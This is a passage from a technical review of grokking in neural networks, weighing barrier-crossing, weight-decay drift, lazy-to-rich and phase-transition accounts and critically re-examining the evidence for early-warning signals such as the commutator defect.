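s − f + βs^(−1/3) = 0

Differentiating the first formula gives β/3 in place of β. The second is correct if the penalty has an extra factor of 3, one for each layer, as in the three-weight example. An appendix to their paper and the analysis by Ladewig and colleagues both include this factor. The paper places the saddle at s = 0.41 and the barrier at 0.003, but 0.41 satisfies neither version. For β = 0.32 and f = 0.8, the two versions give:

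| | Loss as first printed | Loss with the factor of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| β at which the learned state disappears | 1.05 | 0.351 |
| Position of the saddle | 0.002 | 0.093 |
| Barrier for learning the feature | 0.001 | 0.028 |
| Loss of the learned state minus loss of the trap | −0.19 | +0.02 |

In the experiments, the state with both features disappeared at about β = 0.36, which fits the right-hand column. But in that column the supposed trap has a lower loss than the state the network escapes to. The two losses are equal at β = 0.295, so at 0.32 the network that has learned both features is in the metastable state. Its barrier for losing the weaker feature is only 0.009, compared with 0.028 for learning it, so thermal noise would make networks lose the feature more easily than learn it. Using the measured threshold of 0.36 doesn't solve this problem, since it moves the equal-loss point only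 to about 0.302.

A misprint in β might explain this. The figure caption for these runs gives 0.03 instead of 0.32. At 0.03 the learned state would have the lower loss, as the theory requires, but the barrier would be only about 0.00002.

### Whether mini-batch noise can cross it

A more basic problem is that mini-batch noise disappears at the bottom of this kind of trap. In the three-weight network, the gradient for any one weight contains the product of the other two. When all three are zero, the gradient is zero for every training example, so the choice of mini-batch adds no noise. Close to zero, the noise shrinks as u², while the pull of weight decay shrinks only as u. Similarly, in the matrix version, a network that has learned exactly one feature, with its layers balanced, keeps a single feature whichever examples each batch contains.

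Wang and Jacot (2023), in *Implicit bias of SGD in L₂-regularized linear DNNs*, proved a general result of this kind for matrix completion, which means filling in missing entries of a table. The rank of a linear network is the number of independent directions it uses, which here corresponds to the number of features learned. If the network has more than one hidden layer, and the learning rate and weight decay are small enough, mini-batch noise can move it from a higher-rank minimum to a lower-rank one, but the probability of returning is zero. They concluded that thermal noise, which would allow jumps in both directions, is an inadequate model of mini-batch noise.

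Ersoy and Wiesner report jumps from lower to higher rank, which this theorem rules out. The theorem may not cover settings as large as a learning rate of 0.08 and a β of 0.32, but the simpler calculation also suggests that such jumps should not happen. At those settings, decay halves a small weight about every 27 steps, or three to four epochs. Almost nothing of the second feature should be left after 5,500 epochs, and it is unclear what made it grow again.

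Ziyin and Ueda avoided this problem by adding Gaussian noise, which doesn't disappear at zero, to gradient descent. In their linear networks with at least two hidden layers, the loss rose slowly and then dropped steeply, as expected of a network climbing over a barrier. This demonstrates that noise can drive escape in such networks, but not that mini-batch noise does.

The experiments by Wang and Jacot are in one respect closer to grokking, because noise moves a network from a solution that fits only the training data to one that generalises. Their networks saw three entries of a two-by-two table and had to fill in the fourth. A rank-two solution can fit the three known entries and still get the missing one wrong, while the rank-one solution gets it right. In one run, noise moved a three-layer network to rank one at about step 2,000. Wang and Jacot also copied the network at different points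 in the run and trained the copies with less noise and weaker weight decay. Copies made before the jump filled in the wrong value, and those made after it filled in the right one. The jump required a large learning rate and strong weight decay, which prevented the main run from fitting the data closely, and they warn that the average wait for a jump can be extremely long.

### What the straight line shows

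The main quantitative evidence for noise-driven escape comes from a separate experiment. Ersoy and Wiesner started networks in the state with only the stronger feature and measured escape times at five learning rates between 0.0005 and 0.005, averaging over 50 seeds at each. The logarithm of the escape time was nearly linear in B/η, with an R² of 0.991 (1 would be a perfect fit). They inferred a barrier of 0.15 ± 0.05 from the slope.

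They varied only the learning rate and kept the batch size at 64. A lower learning rate also makes each step shorter. If there were no barrier and the time simply grew in proportion to 1/η, a straight line through the same five points would still have an R² of about 0.91. The relevant evidence is therefore the difference between 0.91 and the reported 0.991, which rests on five points. Changing the batch size would be a cleaner test, because it changes the noise without changing the step length. The individual escape times from the 50 seeds could also show whether the distribution is exponential. Even a perfect line wouldn't establish the height of the barrier, since the formula by Mori and colleagues also makes the logarithm of the time linear in B/η, with a slope that depends on the ratio of the losses.

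The inferred barrier is 50 times the 0.003 that Ersoy and Wiesner give for the lowest path, and about five times the recomputed 0.028. They attribute the difference to curvature in the many other directions. But in the formula they use, curvature affects only the constant C, which moves the line up or down without changing its slope. Their correction also has the wrong sign, because the narrow minimum and broad pass they describe should shorten the escape rather than lengthen it. A more likely source of error is the conversion from η/B to a temperature, which depends on a constant estimated from the gradient noise. Any error in that constant changes the inferred barrier by the same factor.

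### Nonlinear networks

Ersoy and Wiesner say that the same mechanism probably operates in nonlinear networks, because networks with sigmoid and tanh units go through similar phase transitions as weight decay varies. Ziyin and Ueda also report such transitions in nonlinear networks. These results are evidence that states can coexist in nonlinear networks, but they don't show that training from random weights gets trapped in one, or that noise ends the delay. The Arrhenius measurements are all from linear networks.

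Researchers can test three of the theory's predictions on ordinary grokking tasks. The first is that generalisation should come in stages, with at most one for each feature. The second is that deeper networks should have higher barriers and longer delays. The reason given is that the threshold at which the learned state disappears falls with depth while the equal-loss point stays finite, but according to the formulas from Ladewig and colleagues, the equal-loss point falls towards zero in very deep networks and the threshold stays finite. The third prediction is that the logarithm of the delay grows in proportion to B/η. It is the easiest to test because researchers only need to change the learning rate and batch size, and don't need to know where the barriers are.

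## Plateaus that need no barrier

A flat or gently sloping path through the loss landscape can delay training even without a barrier. Most rival accounts of grokking rely on such slow movement, but they disagree about what moves the weights.

### Drifting towards smaller weights

*The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) gives an example with two weights. The network computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has to learn addition from a single example, 1 + 1 = 2. Every pair of weights with w₁ + w₂ = 2 fits that example, but only w₁ = w₂ = 1 adds other numbers correctly. Starting from (−1, 1), gradient descent takes about ten steps to get close to (0, 2), where the training loss is almost zero. The training loss has no slope along the line w₁ + w₂ = 2, so only weight decay can move the weights along it. The point on the line with the smallest norm is (1, 1), which the network reaches a few hundred steps later.

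In this example, the curvature of the training loss is the same everywhere, so sharpness stays constant while the network generalises. In the earlier network with ab = 1, by contrast, weight decay lowered the sharpness without changing the network's answers.

In this example, the learning rate η and the weight decay λ set the speed of the drift. Each AdamW step removes a fraction ηλ of every weight, so after t steps the distance to (1, 1) has shrunk to about e^(−ηλt) of its initial value. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, 6.7% of the distance is left after 2,700 steps, and the average squared error on new sums (with inputs from a standard normal distribution) has fallen from 2 to 0.009. Halving either η or λ doubles the number of steps needed.

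*Omnigrok* derives the same dependence by assuming that networks generalise when their weights reach a certain overall size. If the weights start at size w₀ and have to shrink to w_c, the time this takes is proportional to ln(w₀/w_c) and inversely proportional to weight decay. The paper tests this on a small network trained to imitate another network of the same design. When the weights started at twice their usual size, the number of steps to generalise was inversely proportional to weight decay between 0.03 and 1, while the number of steps to memorise the data didn't depend on it. In arithmetic tasks, the weights grow well beyond their initial size during memorisation and fall below it when the network generalises. Holding them at a small fixed size almost eliminated the delay between memorising and generalising.

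Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, proved that training splits into these two phases under fairly general conditions. When weight decay λ is very small, the weights first follow the path they would take without weight decay, until they reach a connected surface of minima. After a time of order 1/λ, they start to drift along that surface towards smaller weights. The proof requires a smooth loss and bounded weights, which excludes classification with cross-entropy, where the weights would keep growing. The proof also does not cover test error, which the drift improves only if solutions with smaller weights generalise better on the task.

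In a matrix completion experiment, Boursier and colleagues generated a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3 and trained a network on half of its entries. The training loss soon fell close to zero, while the rank of the network's matrix was still well above 3. Much later, the rank fell to 3 and the network predicted the missing entries correctly.

Musat's strongest evidence is a simulation of modular addition in which the training loss is exactly zero throughout. The network has 512 hidden units and learns from 70% of the pairs modulo 37. At every step, the simulation sets the output weights to the smallest values that fit the training data perfectly, then moves only the input weights, in the direction that most reduces the total size of both layers. In five runs, test accuracy was no better than guessing for the first 500 steps and perfect after about 2,000. The input weights also arranged the numbers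 in circles, as they do in networks that grok in ordinary training. Since the training loss never rose above zero, the network crossed no barrier in that loss, so a barrier isn't necessary for the delay. However, the simulation assumes that the output weights adapt instantly, and it uses squared error.

A steady drift doesn't by itself explain why generalisation is abrupt, since the test error in the two-weight example falls smoothly. The threshold in accuracy may explain part of the abruptness, but Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, proved that the change of solution itself can also be abrupt. Their networks start with weights α times larger than usual. While the weights are large, a tiny change in their direction is enough to fit the data, so the network fits it using the features it started with. Weight decay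 shrinks the weights in proportion to e^(−ηλt), and this phase ends when the decay has cancelled the factor α, at ηλt ≈ ln α. The network then moves to a solution that fits the data with small weights. This transition is short compared with the wait before it, but it can still take many steps.

They tested this on a 97 × 97 multiplication table with 5% of the entries visible. During the first phase, the network filled every missing entry with zero. With α = 10, a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0001, the formula predicts the transition at about 230,000 steps, but in the experiment it came after roughly a million. The theorem describes the limit of very large α, so a fourfold discrepancy is not surprising.

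Lyu and colleagues also built a dataset for which the early solution was better. Their network learned 32 examples and reached 100% test accuracy, but its accuracy then fell to nearly 50% as training continued, which they call "misgrokking". This is useful evidence for the mechanism because it shows that the drift leads to small weights even when that lowers test accuracy.

### From fixed to learned features

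Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, put the emphasis on features rather than weight size. A network trains lazily if its weights move so little that its output changes almost linearly with them:

f(w) ≈ f(w₀) + ∇f(w₀) · (w − w₀)

Such a network only learns how to combine its initial features, which here are the entries of ∇f(w₀). The combination it learns can fit the training data and still be useless for new cases. On this account, grokking happens when the network later starts to change its features.

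Their main demonstration is a regression task where the target is the square of a weighted sum of D inputs. The number of examples needed to learn it grows as D² with fixed features, but only as D for a network that learns its features. With an amount of data between these two, a lazy network first fits the training set but fails on new cases, then generalises once its features line up with the target. In one run, test loss rose at first because the network was fitting the data with a linear function. It began to fall after 1,000 to 2,000 passes.

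This happened under plain gradient descent with no weight decay. The same was true of a network with 100 hidden units that learned addition modulo 23 from 90% of the pairs. In both cases the weight norm rose while the network generalised, so a shrinking norm can't be the general explanation. Kumar and colleagues' regression task grokked without weight decay, which Boursier and colleagues write is, to their knowledge, impossible for regression tasks.

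Kumar and colleagues also changed the delay by rescaling the network's output. Multiplying the output by a large constant makes the network lazier, since the weights then need to move less to fit the data. A large constant lengthened the delay and a small one removed it almost completely, both in an image classifier and in a one-layer transformer trained with AdamW on modular addition. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) lists other ways to remove the delay, such as scaling up the targets or starting with smaller weights.

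Laziness explains the delay in these networks better than sharpness does. With squared error, multiplying the output by 100 makes the initial curvature about 10,000 times larger, so a researcher who measured only sharpness would see that sharper networks generalise later and might conclude that sharpness causes the delay. But dividing the targets by 100 makes the network equally lazy without raising the curvature, and Kumar and colleagues found that the two kinds of scaling affect the learning curves in the same way.

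The feature account and the drift account overlap when there is weight decay. In the proof by Lyu and colleagues, decay ends the lazy phase by shrinking the weights. Without decay, something else has to end it, and Kumar and colleagues don't have a formula for when that happens. When Lyu and colleagues trained a two-layer network on modular addition without weight decay, it still generalised perfectly in the end, but the transition was no longer abrupt.

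### Phase transitions and glass

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, connect grokking to a phase transition in how networks represent their inputs. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), their theory has one minimum for memorisation and another for generalisation, and the network jumps to the second when it becomes the more stable. The theory also predicts hysteresis and mixed phases. It may involve a barrier, because two states that are stable at once normally have one between them. The theory covers two-layer networks that learn features, whereas Ersoy and Wiesner's calculations use deep linear networks.

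Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, dispute the first-order picture. They compare memorisation to cooling a liquid so quickly that it solidifies as a glass, which is a disordered state, and generalisation to the glass's very slow change afterwards towards a more stable state. To test the idea, they estimated how many settings of a transformer's weights give each combination of training loss and test accuracy. The logarithm of this number is the entropy. There would be an entropy barrier if settings with middling test accuracy were much rarer than both memorising and generalising ones, so that a network would seldom pass from one kind to the other. They found no such barrier on arithmetic tasks, and the generalising settings had higher entropy than the memorising ones.

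This is evidence against one kind of barrier, but networks with similar training loss and test accuracy can still be far apart in weight space, with a loss barrier between them. Zhang and colleagues also built an optimiser that removes the delay and finds generalising networks with large weights. Like the examples from Kumar and colleagues, these networks show that generalisation does not require small weights.

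*Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful test of whether grokking is a phase transition. In physics, a transition is perfectly abrupt only in an infinitely large system, so researchers check whether it becomes more abrupt as the system grows. Bi and colleagues treated the modulus p as the system's size and varied the share of pairs in the training set, as a physicist would vary temperature. They trained two-layer transformers on modular addition for 13 primes from 53 to 251, with ten training shares for each prime and 50 seeds for each combination. A second round covered six primes up to 397 and shares between 36% and 46%.

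They measured how concentrated the network's internal representation was at the end of training. The measure, m, is the logarithm of the variance in its five strongest directions divided by the variance in all the others. From the 50 seeds they calculated

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²)

where the angle brackets are averages over seeds. U is 2/3 if all the seeds agree and falls when a few have extreme values. At a true transition, curves of U for different sizes should cross at the same training share. They did so at around 39% in the first round and 42% in the second.

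The variation between seeds also peaked near the boundary. At a true transition, that peak keeps growing with size, while in a gradual crossover it levels off. A power law fitted the peaks better than a curve that levels off, by 16.8 on the Akaike criterion, a standard score for comparing models. If each of the six primes in the second round supplies one point, the power law left about 16 times less squared error. This is strong support, but it comes from few points, and Bi and colleagues tried only one levelling-off curve.

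The type of transition is unresolved. In the second round, U became negative for the two largest primes, which hints at a first-order transition. But in a first-order transition one would expect the seeds to split into two groups near the boundary, and they didn't.

The study's main limitation for the question of barriers is that it measures the state of networks late in training rather than the delay before they generalise. It shows that the outcome depends abruptly on the amount of data, but this could be true whether a network drifts to the general rule or has to cross a barrier to reach it. The location of the boundary may also depend on how long training lasts. At the study's learning rate of 0.0005 and weight decay of 1, the limit of 40,000 steps corresponds to a clock reading of 20. Delays become very long when data is scarce, so some of the networks below the boundary might have generalised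 with more training.

### Instabilities and rounding errors

Thilak and colleagues (2022), in *The Slingshot Mechanism*, attribute grokking to an instability in adaptive optimisers such as Adam. Such an instability can arise because the running average that scales Adam's steps responds slowly to changes in gradient size. If a gradient that has long been tiny and constant becomes 100 times larger and stays there, then with common settings the steps grow to more than six times their previous size within about ten updates. This can move the weights a long way.

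*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the evidence as a correlation between sudden generalisation and periods of instability and rapid weight growth. Kumar and colleagues point out that instability can't be the general cause, because their networks grokked with plain gradient descent. It could still matter in the standard experiment, which uses AdamW. Instability might even carry a network over a barrier, so this account is compatible with the network having been trapped.

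*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* examines rounding errors in the softmax, which can also cause a plateau. In single precision, adding less than about 0.00000006 to 1 has no effect. Once the right answer's score is about 17 higher than every other score, the computed loss for that example is exactly zero, and the part of the gradient that would raise the score further is rounded to zero. The network may then stop learning, regardless of the landscape. A simple check is to repeat the run in double precision, where the score gap needed is about 37. If the landscape causes the plateau, its length should hardly change.

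### Training without mini-batch noise

Networks can grok when trained with full-batch gradients, which lack the mini-batch noise that would be needed to push them over a barrier. Lyu and colleagues trained a two-layer network on 40% of the pairs for addition modulo 97, using plain full-batch gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.002 and a weight decay of 0.0001. Training accuracy reached 100% within a million steps, while test accuracy was still close to chance. Test accuracy jumped to 100% at around ten million steps. Larger initial weights or weaker weight decay delayed the jump.

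Manir and Rupa also used full-batch gradients throughout. In their comparison of architectures, all five transformers and all five feedforward networks grokked. They trained the feedforward networks with plain momentum instead of AdamW.

These results show that grokking on the standard task doesn't require mini-batch noise, though the noise may still play a part when it is present. Full-batch training also has other sources of disturbance, since gradient descent can oscillate when the curvature reaches 2/η and AdamW has its own instabilities. Musat's simulation is cleaner evidence because it has no noise and follows a path of zero training loss.

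### Reading the weight-decay clock

Experiments with mini-batches can still distinguish the accounts by how the delay depends on the learning rate η. Drift under weight decay of strength λ takes a number of steps proportional to 1/(ηλ). For escape over a barrier, the delay grows exponentially with 1/η, according to the Arrhenius law. Lyu and colleagues also mention Millidge's (2022) proposal that the network wanders at random among equally good solutions. The distance covered by random steps of length η grows with the square root of their number, so the delay under this proposal would be proportional to 1/η².

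Xu trained transformers at learning rates from 0.00003 to 0.01 with weight decay fixed at 1. Across the four operations that grokked, the delay averaged about 200 steps at 0.01 and 2,700 at 0.001. These figures imply very different delays at 0.00003, depending on which of the three mechanisms is responsible. The calculation for the barrier fits (C/η) · e^(b/η) to both delays, with C and b constant. The calculations for the other two mechanisms use only the delay at 0.001.

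| Mechanism | Delay in steps grows as | Delay at 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | 1/η | 90,000 |
| Random walk | 1/η² | 3 million |
| Escape over a barrier | (1/η) · e^(b/η) | 4 billion |
| Xu's measurement | | 136,000 |

Drift is the only one of the three that comes close. The delay at 0.01 is the least reliable of Xu's figures, because memorisation and generalisation overlap at such high learning rates. If the barrier formula is fitted to only the two lower rates, the barrier is less than half the temperature even at 0.00003, and would hardly hold a network back. The formula comes from plain gradient descent with mini-batches, so applying it to AdamW is an approximation.

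The clock gives the same comparison in a form that also covers other experiments. The readings below count from the start of training.

| Experiment | Learning rate | Weight decay | Steps to generalise | Clock reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu | 0.00003 | 1 | 136,000 | 4.1 |
| Xu | 0.001 | 1 | 2,700 | 2.7 |
| Xu | 0.01 | 1 | 200 | 2.0 |
| Xu, slow setting | 0.00005 | 0.1 | 570,000 | 2.9 |
| Lyu and colleagues, full batch | 0.002 | 0.0001 | about 10 million | about 2 |
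| Manir and Rupa, transformers, full batch | 0.001 | 1 | 32,000 to 80,000 | 32 to 80 |

Across Xu's runs, the delay varies by a factor of nearly 3,000, but the reading varies by only a factor of two. The reading at perfect accuracy is also about 2 in Musat's simulation, where each step removes a thousandth of every input weight. These results favour drift as the explanation for the delay in Xu's runs. Harwani's networks, trained with SAM but without weight decay, became flatter and went on memorising, which is also consistent with drift.

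The learning-rate sweep doesn't distinguish weight decay from other explanations, however. Any process that moves the weights steadily in one direction, including slow feature learning, takes about twice as many steps when each step is half as long. Only the slow setting provides evidence about decay. Xu's runs on addition at 0.001 imply that the lower learning rate alone would give a delay of 58,000 steps. The measured delay was ten times that, as expected if tenfold weaker decay slows the drift tenfold. But the slow setting also has an extra layer and a different averaging constant in AdamW, and Xu reports only two runs. The inverse relationship in *Omnigrok* is better controlled, although it comes from a much simpler task.

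The clock's reading at generalisation isn't a universal constant either. At the same learning rate and weight decay, even the fastest of Manir and Rupa's transformers took more than ten times as many steps to generalise as Xu's did on average. Manir and Rupa's models trained on 20% of the pairs instead of 50%, and scarce data is known to lengthen the delay, but the drift account has no formula for how much. Weight decay isn't sufficient for generalisation, since two of Xu's six operations never generalised at any learning rate. It also isn't strictly necessary, because one of the 12 runs without it on the other four operations grokked at step 41,700.

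Chance also matters more than a simple drift would suggest. Manir and Rupa trained five two-layer feedforward networks with identical settings and data, using full-batch gradients, so only the initial weights differed. Three generalised after 22,000 to 34,000 steps and one after 212,000, while the fifth hadn't generalised when training stopped at 400,000. Some initial weights may lead to a longer path along the surface of good solutions, or to a local minimum of weight size on that surface, where the drift would stop. Such a minimum would be a trap after all, but the training loss alone wouldn't reveal it. Restarting the fifth network from its final weights with mini-batch noise would show whether noise can free it.

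## Does the signal come before generalisation?

The learning rate and weight decay already give a rough estimate of when a network will generalise. An early-warning signal has to improve on that estimate, and it must not appear in networks that never generalise. Most of the timing evidence concerns the commutator defect, which Xu tracked first on modular arithmetic and then on two language-like tasks.

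### The reported lead times

In the modular arithmetic runs, the lead time is the number of steps from defect onset to the first step at which test accuracy reaches 90%. At a learning rate of 0.001, the lead time averaged 1,117 steps and ranged from 600 to 1,600 across the 12 runs that generalised (four operations with three seeds each). In one subtraction run, onset came at step 2,000 and generalisation at step 3,600.

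Xu then fitted a power law across the whole learning-rate sweep:

lead time = C · (generalisation time)^α

The exponent α was 1.27 ± 0.03, so doubling the time to generalise multiplies the lead by about 2.4. The lead made up 24% of the time to generalisation at a learning rate of 0.003, 43% at 0.001 and 95% at 0.00003. Xu concludes that the warning improves on slow runs, where it is most useful.

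The follow-up found exponents above 1 on both of its tasks. One is SCAN, a benchmark in which a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In the other, the network reads a string of 24 brackets and predicts how deeply nested each position is.

| Task | Training examples | Runs that generalised | Runs in the fit | Exponent | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular arithmetic | 4,704 | 72 | 43 | 1.27 | 0.97 |
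| SCAN commands | 2,048 | 12 | 11 | 1.18 | 0.990 |
| Bracket depth | 50 | 15 | 14 | 1.13 | 0.908 |

The last row contains a small error. Xu reports 14 runs, but the results table lists 15, and only a fit to all 15 reproduces the published exponent and R².

### Why the exponent exceeds 1

Lead time is generalisation time minus onset time, so the power law relates generalisation time to a large part of itself. Statisticians call this a part-whole correlation. Suppose onset always came at step 1,000, whatever the network was doing. A run that generalised at step 2,000 would have a lead of 1,000 steps, and one that generalised at step 4,000 would have a lead of 3,000. Doubling the generalisation time would triple the lead, which corresponds to an exponent of about 1.6. If generalisation time instead rose from 50,000 to 100,000 steps, the lead would slightly more than double, and the exponent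 would be just above 1.

If onset is constant, the exponent at any point equals the generalisation time divided by the lead, so it is always above 1. More generally, the exponent is above 1 whenever onset grows more slowly than generalisation time. R² is high for a similar reason, because the lead in slow runs is nearly the whole of the generalisation time and the two are almost bound to be strongly correlated.

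The SCAN results show how little onset moves. The values in each row are in the same order of seeds.

| Learning rate | Onset (step) | Generalisation (step) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 3,000 | 115,000 |
| 0.00005 | 1,000; 2,000; 2,000 | 14,500; 27,000; 14,000 |
| 0.0001 | 700; 1,700; 1,000 | 6,500; 7,000; 7,200 |
| 0.0005 | 1,000; 1,500; 1,500 | 1,800; 16,000; 4,000 |
| 0.001 | 800; none | 1,700; 2,500 |

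Onset stays between 700 and 3,000 steps, while generalisation ranges from 1,700 to 115,000. The fit produces nearly the same scaling law without measuring onset. Replacing every measured onset with step 1,000 gives an exponent of 1.21 and an R² of 0.985, compared with the published 1.18 and 0.990. Other constants between 700 and 1,500 give exponents from 1.13 to 1.47.

Comparing onset directly with generalisation time avoids the problem. Across the 11 SCAN runs, a tenfold longer time to generalise goes with an onset only 1.9 times later. The R² is 0.56, and it falls to 0.34 without the slowest run. Even this weak relationship may come from the learning rate, which affects both times. At a learning rate of 0.0005, the defect began to rise at step 1,500 for two seeds, but one generalised 2,500 steps later and the other 14,500 steps later. The onset time could not have been used to predict which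 delay would follow.

Xu suggests using the power law to predict when generalisation will follow a rise in the defect. But the law takes the generalisation time, the quantity to be predicted, as an input. It also fails within the range of the data. For the slowest SCAN run, which generalised at step 115,000, the fitted formula gives a lead of about 140,000 steps, which would put the onset before training began. Any such law with an exponent above 1 fails this way at long enough generalisation times, because the predicted lead grows faster than the generalisation time.

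The bracket results are weaker still. The exponent of 1.13 has a standard error of 0.10, so it is not clearly different from 1. It also depends on a single run in which onset came just 200 steps before generalisation. Without that run, the exponent is 0.97. An earlier analysis with only three learning rates gave 0.91. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the order is reversed. The seed with the earliest onset (step 1,000) generalised last, at step 44,000, and the seed with the latest onset (step 13,500) generalised first, at step 29,000.

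At a learning rate of 0.001, all three bracket runs had their onset at step 200, though they generalised at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500. The onset rule takes its baseline from the first three measurements, and with a measurement every 100 steps, step 200 is one of them. The rule could hardly have detected anything sooner, and what it detected probably belongs to the start of training.

In the modular arithmetic sweep, onset moved more. The averages imply that lowering the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.00003 delayed onset about fivefold, from near step 1,600 to near step 8,000, while it delayed generalisation 50-fold. On the weight-decay clock (learning rate times weight decay times steps), the value at generalisation rose only from 2.7 to 4.1, but the value at onset fell from about 1.6 to 0.24. Onset is more likely tied to the fitting of the training data, after which shrinking gradients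 can raise the defect by themselves, than a fixed stage on the way to generalisation, in which case the two values would be expected to change together.

The best evidence that the defect tracks something relevant comes from the original 12 runs, which used a constant learning rate. They generalised between steps 2,000 and 3,700, a range of 1,700 steps, but their leads varied by only 1,000. Onset must therefore have come at least 700 steps later in the slowest run than in the fastest. The slow and fast runs were mostly trained on different operations, so this suggests that onset comes later on harder tasks. It doesn't show that onset can predict which of several seeds will generalise first on the same task.

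### Coming first is not enough

Onset came before generalisation 12 times out of 12. Xu reports a sign test, which gives this result a probability of 1 in 4,096 if onset were equally likely to come before or after generalisation. But a signal that marks when the network has memorised its training data would pass the same test. It would also have given a longer average lead, roughly 2,200 steps, since memorisation was complete by about step 500. Yet it would be useless for predicting generalisation, because it would appear in every network that memorises, whether or not it later generalises.

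In the follow-up, Xu measured how far two of the matrices in an attention layer are from commuting, and reports that this quantity peaks no later than generalisation in all six runs. The peak comes at step 600 in all three bracket runs and at step 1,500 in all three SCAN runs, so its timing doesn't help predict which seeds will generalise sooner on the same task. In one bracket run, generalisation also came at step 600, so the peak did not come first.

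The length of the lead depends heavily on how one defines generalisation. For its power laws, the follow-up requires 98% test accuracy in three consecutive evaluations, but later it uses the first step with 95%.

| Task and learning rate | Average lead, 98% sustained | Average lead, first 95% |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, 0.0001 | 5,767 | 2,033 |
| Bracket depth, 0.001 | 4,733 | 800 |

In the bracket task, most of the longer lead therefore comes after the network has first reached 95%, when a warning is no longer needed. The stricter criterion is useful because accuracy can oscillate. In one bracket run at a learning rate of 0.01, accuracy first passed 98% at step 900 but did not stay there for three evaluations until step 11,900. For an early warning, however, the relevant moment is when test accuracy starts to rise. The modular arithmetic paper uses another criterion, 90%, which makes the three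 exponents hard to compare.

Xu's figures for the slow setting, with a learning rate of 0.00005, conflict. A table lists the average lead as about 558,000 steps, or 0.55 of the time to generalisation. But generalisation came at about 570,000 steps, so the share would be 0.98. A plot of one of the two runs shows onset at about 185,000 steps and generalisation at about 585,000, a lead of 400,000. For the average to be 558,000, the other run would need a lead of 716,000 steps, which is more than it took to generalise. The share of 0.55 is compatible with the plot and implies an average lead of a little over 310,000 steps.

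### Missed onsets and false alarms

Xu calls defect onset necessary but not sufficient for grokking. The learning-rate sweep weakens the claim that onset is necessary. It covered six operations at six learning rates with three seeds each, or 108 runs. Four of the operations generalised at every rate, which makes 4 × 6 × 3 = 72 runs if every seed succeeded. Only 43 had a detectable onset, so about 29 networks generalised without one.

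Some of these gaps arise because networks at the highest learning rate generalised too quickly to be measured many times, and their defect peaked not far above the floor in the onset rule. But the two highest rates account for only 24 runs, at least one of which had an onset, so at least six of the missing onsets must come from slower runs, where the warning is supposed to work best. The fit may also be selective, since a power law can't include a run whose onset came at the same time as generalisation or after it. On SCAN, one of the 12 networks that generalised had no onset.

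False alarms are the more serious problem. Two of the six operations never generalised, but the defect still rose to between 30 and 50 times its early value in those runs. That passes the tenfold threshold, and even a 30-fold rise passes the floor of 20 if the early value was above about 0.7. The defect rose at least 513-fold in the runs that generalised and at most 47-fold in these controls, so a 100-fold threshold would separate the two groups. But the separation is clear only in hindsight, because the curves overlap early on. A higher threshold would also give less warning, and Xu doesn't report how much less.

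Even a higher threshold might not help with networks trained without weight decay, because their defect accelerated about as much as in the runs that generalised. Xu acknowledges that growth in the defect does not distinguish runs that will generalise from those that will not. On this view, the defect shows only that the landscape is changing.

The follow-up nevertheless reports no false positives, based on six control runs without weight decay. Xu counted how many of these runs generalised, and none did. A false positive is a control run in which the defect passes the threshold but the network doesn't generalise, and the paper gives no count of those. One SCAN run and one bracket run with normal weight decay also failed to generalise. They would be the most useful controls, but the tables of onset times omit them.

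### Other detectors from 2026

Besides counting false alarms, a fair test would fix the alarm rule in advance and apply it to runs not used to choose it. It would also compare the detector with signals that take almost no compute, such as the training loss, the size of the weights and the length of the gradient. Gradient length is the obvious comparison for the commutator defect.

Several groups have proposed detectors that don't use curvature. *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (Xu, 2026) looks at the directions of recent weight updates. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measures how many directions the network's internal representation uses. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (Wang, Ying and Kanamori, 2026) tracks the probabilities that the network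 assigns to correct answers.

| Signal | Generalising runs with the signal | Other runs with the signal | Lead (steps) | Tested on held-out runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commutator defect, modular arithmetic | 12 of 12 | Not counted | 1,117 (mean) | No |
| Gap between update directions | 12 of 12 | 1 of 24 | Measured afterwards | No |
| Representation entropy, addition | 10 of 10 | 1 of 1 | 1,020 (mean) | Forecasts only |
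| Representation entropy, permutations | 5 of 10 | Not tested | Not given | No |
| Answer probabilities, addition | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 (median) | Yes |

#### The gap between update directions

Xu takes the last 20 updates to the attention weights and calculates how much of their combined movement lies along each of several perpendicular directions. The signal is a fall in the gap between the second and third largest amounts. In the 12 runs that generalised, the gap fell by a factor of 15 to 110. Most of the 24 controls had no weight decay, so they are easy to tell apart from the runs that generalised. The six controls with weight decay are a better comparison, and five of them showed no such fall.

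These numbers are promising, but they compare the gap early in training with the gap after generalisation. They are evidence that the runs end up different, but don't establish that anyone could have told them apart beforehand. The gap also grows with the square of the update length, so the average 40-fold fall in these runs could come from updates that are 6.3 times shorter but otherwise unchanged. Dividing the gap by the total movement would remove this effect.

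It is also unclear what the one exception was. Xu describes it as a run on an operation that does not generalise, but Xu's modular arithmetic paper describes it as a run without weight decay that generalised late, at step 41,700. If the second description is correct, the run would be a success for the detector.

Similar signals don't come before generalisation on every task. In modular arithmetic, a related gap within the attention matrices closed about 1,000 steps before generalisation, but Xu found that it closed after generalisation on SCAN and the bracket task. Another possible signal, the share of a network's movement along its main direction, began to fall before generalisation in modular arithmetic and on the bracket task, but was still rising on SCAN when the network generalised.

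#### Representation entropy

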